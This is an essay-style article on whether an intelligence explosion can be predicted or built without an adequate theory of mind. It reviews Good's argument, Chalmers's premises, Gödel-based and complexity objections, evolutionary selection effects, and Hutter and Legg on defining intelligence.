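# Whether an intelligence explosion is feasible when the nature of mind is poorly understood

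## What an intelligence explosion is, and the objection from lack of theory

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design more capable machines, which do the same in turn, so that machine capability rises far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether this can happen, when it would start and how fast it would go. Some sceptics accept that it may be possible but argue that nobody can predict when it would happen, because science has no adequate account of what intelligence is or how it arises.

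For about half a century the question interested futurists more than engineers. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this changed within a few years, as the major AI companies took up the idea and investors began funding start-ups devoted to it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judges that the gains in research productivity have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but are probably getting close.

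### Good's argument

The standard statement of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most writers now call this a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Since people designed the first such machine, it could presumably design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

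Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumes, without saying so, that the first machine makes a second, the second makes a third, and each is better than the last at making its successor. Good's definition supports only the first of these steps. The gains might shrink with each generation, and capability would then level off not far above the starting point. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many writers have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument around an explicit premise about how much each generation gains.

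Good had reached the same conclusion by a different argument in a short 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms accounted for only about a million of them, so he reckoned that most of the difficulty lay at the lower levels of intelligence. Going from lizard to baby would cost many times more money, and going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add a small percentage. Engineers would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than in any science before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it unlikely.

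He also gave dates, guessing 1978 in the 1962 essay "for what it is worth". In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he repeated an argument that one would exist within a few decades. No such machine had been built when the century ended. Good described his 1965 conclusions as mainly his own opinions, and the figures he gave concern hardware and money. He expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, compared such machines with the roughly five billion neurons of the human cortex, and hoped that the feats of people working closely with computers would attract large grants.

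### What Good thought a designer must know

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," which, as Gizmodo has noted, people almost always leave out when they quote his famous paragraph. In the next sentence, which bears directly on the objection from lack of theory, he wrote that to design such a machine "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". Little of the paper is about the intelligence explosion itself, and most of the rest is about memory, meaning and the brain.

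Good tried to supply some of the missing understanding with his "subassembly" theory. He adapted it from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that the brain represents something like a word or a familiar phrase by a "cell assembly", a very large set of neurons that become active together within about half a second. Good supposed that each assembly contains smaller, more densely connected subassemblies. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly becomes active next. An association between two ideas would consist largely of the subassemblies they share.

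Good applied the theory to people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Because each digit occurs many times, the next digit can't be determined from the last one alone, but it usually can be from the last six. Subassemblies that fade at different rates would preserve a trace of all six digits and their order. Good wanted this kind of physical account because he thought a machine would have to embody both memory and meaning to handle language and recall facts as people do.

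Even so, he thought builders needed much less than a complete theory. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. They would have to set the network's parameters correctly, which Good thought they would do by successive approximation, combining speculation, theory and experiment. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that builders could make up for a lack of ingenuity by spending money on a larger machine. As an illustration, he suggested that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and so might a much more carelessly designed one of 10¹³. Good's view therefore supports the claim that builders needed to know more about the brain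 than anyone knew in 1965, which is much weaker than the claim that they need an adequate theory of the mind.

### Terms, and three separate questions

Recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, occurs when an AI system's work makes the next system better at that same work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it causes, and the "singularity" as the supposed end state. The loop can run without causing an explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where people still do nearly all the work, and for cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

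Human-level AI means an AI system that can do the intellectual work people can do, including AI research. A theory of the mind, in the sense that matters here, is a scientific account of what intelligence is, how it arises and how it varies with its causes. (Psychologists use the similar phrase "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute thoughts to others, which is a different subject.)

Some recent definitions of an intelligence explosion can be applied without a theory of the mind. Chan and colleagues, for example, define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. Ord observes that recent mathematical models often track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, which avoids the very hard problem of measuring intelligence. But strictly speaking, these models describe an explosion in the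 amount of research labour, and a model of rising intelligence is still missing.

Whichever definition one adopts, it helps to separate three questions. The first is whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all. The second is the arrival date, or when human-level AI or a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement first exists. The third is takeoff speed, or how quickly capability rises once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue separately for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and for a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow it. *Takeoff*, an introductory text from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, also treats timelines and takeoff speeds as related but distinct. A slow or fast takeoff could follow either an early or a late arrival.

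The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, shows that whether a process can sustain itself, when it will start and how fast it will go can depend on different facts. Yudkowsky recounts it at the start of his paper, but warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The key quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. A self-sustaining reaction was possible if k could exceed 1. When it would start depended on how high the team stacked its bricks of uranium and graphite, and Fermi had calculated that the threshold lay between the 56th and 57th layers. How fast it would go depended on the small fraction of neutrons (0.6%) that uranium releases after a delay. In the actual pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Had k reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed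 neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi could answer all three questions because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, or knows how hard it should be to improve a general AI by adding resources or reworking its methods.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection from lack of theory concerns the arrival date. It runs as follows:

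1. Self-improving machine intelligence is possible in principle.
2. Building it requires an adequate theory of the mind.
3. We have no such theory.
4. Nobody can predict when anyone will find one.
5. Therefore nobody can say when self-improving machine intelligence will arrive.

Premise 1 is the concession that a machine could be intelligent. The objection is about when such a machine could be built, so it is aimed at people who already agree that one could exist.

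The argument depends mainly on premise 2. If builders need the theory, they cannot build the machine until the theory exists, though they may build it much later. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves are the best-known defenders of a view like this. Good's own remarks do not go this far, for the reasons given above.

Premise 3 is the least controversial of the four, and people who take an intelligence explosion seriously often grant it. For example, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* relies on research into human expertise because AI research had no precise theory of how a system acquires cognitive capabilities. The paper concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

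Premise 4 can mean two things. On a weaker reading, nobody can name the year in which the theory will come. That is surely true, but it is true of most discoveries, and it still allows sensible odds, such as "unlikely within five years". If someone could defend those odds for the theory, then by premise 2 the machine would also be unlikely within five years. On a stronger reading, nobody can give even rough odds that deserve any trust. Only the stronger reading leads to a conclusion that should trouble a careful forecaster, who never claimed to know the year. It is also much harder to defend, because the objector has to show that no evidence of any kind bears on when the theory will come.

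The conclusion might hold even without premise 2. If builders can get by with trial and error and never need a theory of the mind, forecasters might still need one. Yudkowsky imagines a Fermi who knows nothing about atoms and keeps adding uranium bricks to see what will happen. He could well start a chain reaction, but he could not have said beforehand which layer of bricks would do it. In this version, a theory of the mind is needed to predict when the machine will be built, but not to build it. The question is then whether a forecaster can locate the threshold using anything short of a theory, such as past trends.

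Conclusion (5) is easy to overstate, since it is compatible with an arrival next year, in three centuries, or never. A sceptic who argues that thinking machines must be a long way off because we do not understand the mind is making a forecast, and a strong reading of premise 4 rules it out along with Good's forecast of 1978. Non-sceptics can also accept (5). Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of a very fast takeoff, lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we would like to know but probably cannot.

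Another version of the objection concerns takeoff speed. In a 2010 survey that Yudkowsky quotes, Anders Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He suggested that the problem was so hard because it seemed to require "an understanding of the general nature of super-human minds". Even a complete theory of the human mind might not provide this, since builders might know how to make its equal but not how much harder the next improvement would be. Sandberg also mentioned a less demanding alternative, which was to find some way to bound the capacities and growth rates of superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's hopes are similarly modest. He does not expect calculations as exact as Fermi's, but thinks it may be possible to work out whether self-improvement would die out or compound.

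Conitzer finds a similar gap when he asks what a successful takeoff would produce. It might be a stronger version of today's software, machines that run factories and build more of them, or a system whose concepts people could not follow at all. He doubts that anyone has thought much about which to expect.

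## Possibility in principle: brains, evolution and Chalmers's argument

The objection from lack of theory concedes that self-improving machine intelligence is possible in principle. Some philosophers have argued that no machine could think as people do, and if they are right, there is no arrival date to predict. Chalmers (2010) makes the fullest philosophical case for this possibility in *The Singularity*, using "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He set the argument out in numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

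### The three premises

Chalmers counts a machine as "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and as "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
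3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give this argument as a talk and complained, in an article for the think tank IEET, that Chalmers never defined his three kinds of AI and gave no reasons for his premises. Chalmers's paper defines all three and argues for the premises.

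"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so superintelligence should come within centuries, with perhaps an extra century allowed. These are upper limits, so they do not rule out superintelligence next year. Prinz (2013), one of the philosophers who responded to the paper, took them to mean that it will not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Chalmers himself guessed that human-level AI would be surprising within three decades but more likely than not before 2100.

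A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision not to build them. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are people not wanting such machines or actively preventing them. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try prevention, because a foreign power might then get there first. Someone who doesn't know how to build such a machine lacks the capacity to build it, so ignorance is not a defeater. A sceptic who expects ignorance about the mind to delay builders for a thousand years therefore has to deny premise 1.

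Chalmers's argument for premise 2 relies on an extendible method, which is a method that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible in any obvious way. Machine learning probably is, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The premise requires only a small improvement, enough to surpass the most intelligent human.

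Premise 3 depends on a much stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators. If the thesis is true, it can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and after 49 such steps intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the creators' level.

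Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is somewhat plausible, since small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing designed the computer, for example, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also notes that the thesis needs to hold only for some type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Sceptical philosophers have since argued that even this assumes too much about growth. In a reply to 26 commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible, and says he was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined the thesis.

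The reply also includes a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make Good's conclusion believable. A defender has to show that designing machines differs from teaching people in a way that would allow an explosion.

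None of this requires an agreed account of what intelligence is. Chalmers shows that one can replace "intelligence" in the argument with a narrower ability, as long as having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. If better programmers can write programs that are even better programmers, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. Which abilities would rise with it is an open question, though Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

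### Copying a brain

Chalmers's main support for premise 1 is the argument from brain emulation. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation of it would be AI. By "machine" he means a system of parts that behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other bodily organ seem to. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. Physical processes can in principle be simulated to any desired accuracy, so if the brain is a physical machine, emulating it should be possible.

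This argument is meant to work without a theory of the mind. Someone copying a brain has to know how each part affects its neighbours, but not why the parts together can do algebra. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology, which is close to premise 2 of the objection from lack of theory. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI "without much theoretical understanding", and that understanding might come later, once researchers could experiment on the emulation.

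Someone copying a brain still needs to know a great deal about it. Some details of a neuron affect how a person behaves and others presumably don't, and a copyist who can't tell which is which has to copy far more than necessary. Simulating every molecule would be possible in principle, but might not be possible within centuries. When Arkady Plotnitsky, another of the commentators, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate within centuries, Chalmers estimated that it would take until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for any remaining structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants" and said they were not science.

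Chalmers included the body and its surroundings because several commentators thought intelligence depended on more than processing information. Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. He thinks such requirements would make the project bigger but not impossible, because builders can supply whatever turns out to be necessary, such as a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems.

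A dualist might still deny that the brain is a machine, holding that some nonphysical process helps to steer behaviour and that nobody could emulate or create it artificially. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind. Even so, he writes that the matter isn't entirely settled while we know so little about the brain and consciousness. Our ignorance about the mind therefore leaves some doubt about whether human-level AI is possible, as well as about when it might arrive. The doubt about whether it is possible is small, because every other organ has turned out to work mechanically.

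### Why consciousness doesn't matter here

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The answers might satisfy a native speaker, yet the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that even a perfect emulation of a brain need not have a mind. Ned Block made a related objection. Searle was not claiming that thinking requires something beyond the physical. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Searle called "our bodies with our brains" machines.

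Chalmers rejects these objections because he thinks a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have its understanding and consciousness. But his argument doesn't rely on this view. He stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour (the physical outputs a system produces) and dispositions to behave. If a machine produces apparently superintelligent outputs, it will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

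The stipulation suits the subject because an intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and a chip design works equally well whether or not its designer understood it in Searle's sense. Searle's objection therefore doesn't affect whether the design process can continue, though it would matter a great deal in deciding whether to give such a machine rights, or whether a person could survive by having their brain copied into a computer.

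### Gödel's theorem

Other critics argue that people can do things no computer could do. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, based his argument on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic has a formula that in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this formula, it would contradict itself. The formula is therefore unprovable in the system, which makes it true.

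The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains how Lucas applies the theorem to minds. The arithmetical truths that a given machine can produce correspond to the theorems of some formal system. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as a truth but a person can see to be true. So the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. Lucas wrote in 1961 that the theorem seemed to him to disprove mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. By 1990 he was describing his argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof", to be applied to each proposed machine in turn.

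But the formula is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. To see that the formula is true, a person must first see that the system is consistent, and it's doubtful that anyone could do this for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. An early reply in the journal *Philosophy*, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". It claimed only that such an argument could not settle whether mechanism was true.

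Chalmers also replies that, even if Lucas is right, the case for an intelligence explosion does not require the machine to be a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, who defends an argument similar to Lucas's, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that it is a mechanical system. If so, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Chalmers makes a similar point about Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols but allowed that it might work mechanically in some other way, perhaps as a network of simple connected units. This reply leaves machine intelligence possible, but if Penrose is right, engineers could not reach human-level AI with ordinary computers alone and would need physics that nobody yet knows to build it.

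Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used the theory of computation to argue against a later step. He argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine that can compute things they can't, so an explosion that began with ordinary AI could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replies that intelligence is different from computational power in this sense. If people can compute only what computers can, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, though their intelligence differs enormously. That class could also include machines as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse.

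### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer a newer impossibility argument in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport reconstructs their argument, the brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. Emulation would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and no such model of a complex system is possible. On this argument, human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is an intelligence explosion.

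They call a system complex, roughly, if standard statistical methods can't capture it. Averaging its behaviour over space and time loses information, and what it does next depends on much more than its last one or two steps. They think even an approximate model of such a system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality".

Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that "cannot" has two meanings in this argument. It may mean that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, and compare it with the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they give no proof of that kind. They say that such a method would require a discovery more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as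 Feynman and Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that builders need such an accurate model. A simulation of a particular person's brain might well diverge from what that person does, but two physical copies of the same brain in slightly different rooms would also diverge, and both would still be intelligent. Human-level AI only has to perform within the range of human ability, and people themselves get by with incomplete models of the world. Engineers also build steam engines and computers, which are among Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems, without being able to model them perfectly.

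At least one of the book's claims has fared badly. According to the book, it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation, taken as a whole. Rapaport doesn't think ChatGPT understands what it writes, but he allows that it arguably does respond in this way, which is what matters by Chalmers's behavioural standard. Rapaport has shown only that a practical difficulty with today's mathematics doesn't prove human-level AI impossible, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is possible.

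### Evolution, and why observers always find that it worked

Chalmers's second argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought. If an unintelligent process could do it, people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. This argument also doesn't need a theory of the mind, since natural selection produced intelligence without one.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In the more literal version, engineers would rerun evolution on computers. They estimated the computing power needed from the number of neurons alive at any time, about 10²⁵, most of them in insects and other small animals. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer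 of the time ran at 10¹⁶. At the prevailing rate of progress, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would yield about fifteen tenfold gains, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could do better than nature by selecting only for intelligence and skipping problems such as disease, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. They doubted that literally repeating evolution on computers would succeed. In the looser version of the argument, evolution's success merely suggests that producing intelligence isn't extremely difficult, so clever engineers will find their own way to do it. This version doesn't require an estimate of the computation, but it needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers.

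Both versions assume that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, but we can't infer this just from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, all observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone would be in such a room after heads, but only one person in a hundred after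 tails, so you should be about 99% confident of heads. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before learning your room number, you should then think tails a hundred times more likely than heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption removes the problem for evolution, because far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily. It favours easy evolution over the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence. Many people will find that hard to accept. The assumption also implies that the world certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one gave that idea any initial probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence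 of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look at the details of how life developed on Earth.

Some of those details are encouraging. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving brains like these from primitive nervous systems probably did not require extraordinary luck.

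This evidence comes only from animals much less intelligent than humans, though. In slides on the same problem, Shulman suggests that human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. But there may be a very difficult step between crows or chimpanzees and people, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to build on. We cannot tell which is true from the animals alone.

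The timing of evolution on Earth is further evidence about how many improbable steps led to intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson considered "hard steps", evolutionary changes so improbable that each would on average take longer than a planet remains habitable. Hanson compared them to locks that a person has one hour to pick by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, however hard each was, and about as much time will have been left at the end. Earth has about a billion habitable years left, out of more than five billion, and we would expect less if there had been many hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven of them, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

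The same reasoning implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This fits Good's guess that most of the difficulty lay at the lower levels of intelligence, although one very hard step could still stop engineers. Carter's reasoning also suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, since otherwise it should have appeared much earlier.

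Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not "cripple" it. Chalmers accepted that their worries, together with the problem of complexity, were enough to give the argument a secondary role, and he now rests his case mainly on emulation. Selection effects don't weaken the emulation argument, because the brain exists and people can examine it, however unlikely it was to evolve.

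### What an existence proof gives

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent animals to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. Unless some form of dualism is true, the brain likewise shows that matter arranged in a certain way can do everything people do intellectually. Someone can know this without knowing what the arrangement is or why it works, so premise 1 of the objection from lack of theory doesn't depend on having a theory.

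The proof applies only to what already exists. We have no example of anything far more intelligent than a person, so the case for superintelligence relies on more general arguments. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. He adds that even if it had, greater speed might provide much of the advantage. A being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be well beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were. These arguments are reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than an example would be.

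The brain's existence also doesn't show how to build AI or how long it will take. Someone watching birds in 1500 had conclusive evidence that flight was possible, but could not have known that powered aircraft were four centuries away. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes to AI, and doubts only the last. He acknowledged in 2010 that every route had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed, though many were reasonable at the time. He bases his estimate of "within centuries" on the progress he expects in neuroscience and computing. A sceptic can therefore accept that the brain proves machine intelligence possible and still reject the time limit in premise 1.

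## What a theory of the mind would have to explain

Premise 3 of the objection from lack of theory, that we have no adequate theory of the mind, is easy to accept partly because it combines several different theories. One would explain consciousness, and another would explain how brains produce thought. A third would define intelligence and provide a way to measure it. A fourth would predict how intelligence grows with computing power, data and better design, and where that growth stops. Researchers have made much more progress on some of these than on others, and a builder or forecaster may need only one of them.

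### Consciousness

Neuroscientists know a good deal about which brain activity accompanies conscious experience, but they don't agree on why any brain activity comes with experience. According to global workspace theory, consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the brain, while according to integrated information theory it is a certain kind of causal structure. In 2025 a group of laboratories published an experiment that supporters of both theories helped design, and the results went against some predictions of each.

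The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks we may never explain consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he argued that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that human minds can't form the concept of that property, much as a monkey can't understand physics. Through introspection we learn about our experiences but not about the neurons behind them. When we observe the brain we see neurons, and whatever we infer to explain what they do will be another physical process. McGinn thinks neither method could lead us to the property that connects neurons to experience.

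McGinn's view and premise 2, that builders need a theory of the mind, would together imply that people will never design a thinking machine, which is a much stronger claim than that the date is unknown. But McGinn's argument is about why brain activity comes with experience. It gives no reason to think that people can't understand how a brain adds numbers or plans a journey, and programmers have written software that does both. McGinn also thinks consciousness is a natural product of brains. Evolution produced it without any understanding of it, so engineers might also produce it by accident.

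Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour, so his argument doesn't need machines to be conscious. Consciousness could still matter if it affected what a system can do. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if consciousness improves performance at some well-defined task, a test of performance will register the improvement, and that otherwise people who want capable machines can ignore it.

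*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports an argument that predictions about AI are impossible because nobody fully understands consciousness or morality, so research on AI safety is a waste of time. The paper replies that ignorance is a poor reason not to prepare. This is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that prediction is impossible. Forecasting what machines will be able to do requires no view about what they will feel. The lack of a theory of consciousness therefore doesn't stop anyone from building an intelligent machine, predicting when one will be built, or estimating how fast it would improve.

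### How brains produce thought

Biologists understand single neurons quite well but large networks of them poorly. Since 1986 they have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2024 a consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Even with the worm's diagram, no one can predict everything the worm does, because the diagram doesn't record how strong each connection is or how chemical signals alter it.

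The brain's raw computing power is easier to estimate. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reports that three methods all give between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second: counting neurons and synapses, scaling up from simulations of tiny pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition software with the part of the brain that processes sound. This figure suggests how large a computer someone might need, but not what program to run on it. The optimists Hutter describes expected a single computer to match the brain within 20 to 30 years, and simply believed that the software would follow soon after.

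This gap in our knowledge is an obstacle to whole brain emulation, the route Chalmers mainly relies on. Because of it, no one can say with much confidence when emulation will work. Engineers who train a network on data don't face the same obstacle, unless some part of thought can be achieved only by imitating the brain. A full account of the brain might not help much in predicting takeoff speed for a machine that works differently. An emulation is easier to predict in one respect, because a faster computer would run the same emulated person faster.

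### A society run at higher speed

Hutter asks whether that kind of speed-up would be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world, like the online game Second Life, whose inhabitants are simulated human minds that design the computers they run on. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes them two years of work. After the first doubling they live twice as fast, so the next takes one year by our clocks, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but Hutter thinks it could go a very long way.

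If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings by the same factor, their clocks, conversations and weather keep pace with their thoughts. They would notice the change only if they could see the world outside, which would seem to slow down. People outside see the inhabitants speed up. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually they may be unable to tell the activity from random noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Neither group observes intelligence exploding, and Hutter asks in what sense it has exploded.

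Hutter also considers using the computing power to run more inhabitants at the old speed. The society would then make more inventions per year, but no individual would be more intelligent. One might regard the whole society as a single mind, as people sometimes regard an ant colony, though Hutter sees no clear connection between the number of people making a decision and its quality. Alternatively, the computing power could speed up the inhabitants but not their surroundings. They would have more time to think about everything they observed and should make better decisions, perhaps up to a limit set by how much they had observed.

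In the uniform case, only speed has exploded, and each inhabitant makes the same decisions as before when given the same experiences. But the society has sped up relative to our world, and Hutter accepts that speeding up an agent but not its environment makes the agent's decisions more intelligent per unit of the environment's time. If the inhabitants design chips for factories in our world, they may have years to think about a design that we receive the next day. Chan and colleagues use a definition of an intelligence explosion in which years of AI progress arrive within months. This could meet that definition even though nobody in the society is cleverer than a person. Predicting when chips will improve therefore does not require solving Hutter's puzzle.

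Hutter thought an explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if the inhabitants kept improving their algorithms. He gave little argument for this, and it has since become one of the most disputed claims in the subject.

### What intelligence is

Hutter concluded that he could make progress on his puzzle by defining intelligence. He and Shane Legg had collected more than 70 definitions from psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers, and settled on defining it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* they turned this definition into a formula.

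Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. It wins a dollar if it is right. An agent that always guesses one will do well if the coins are fair, but a more intelligent agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess. They don't specify how the agent works inside. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.

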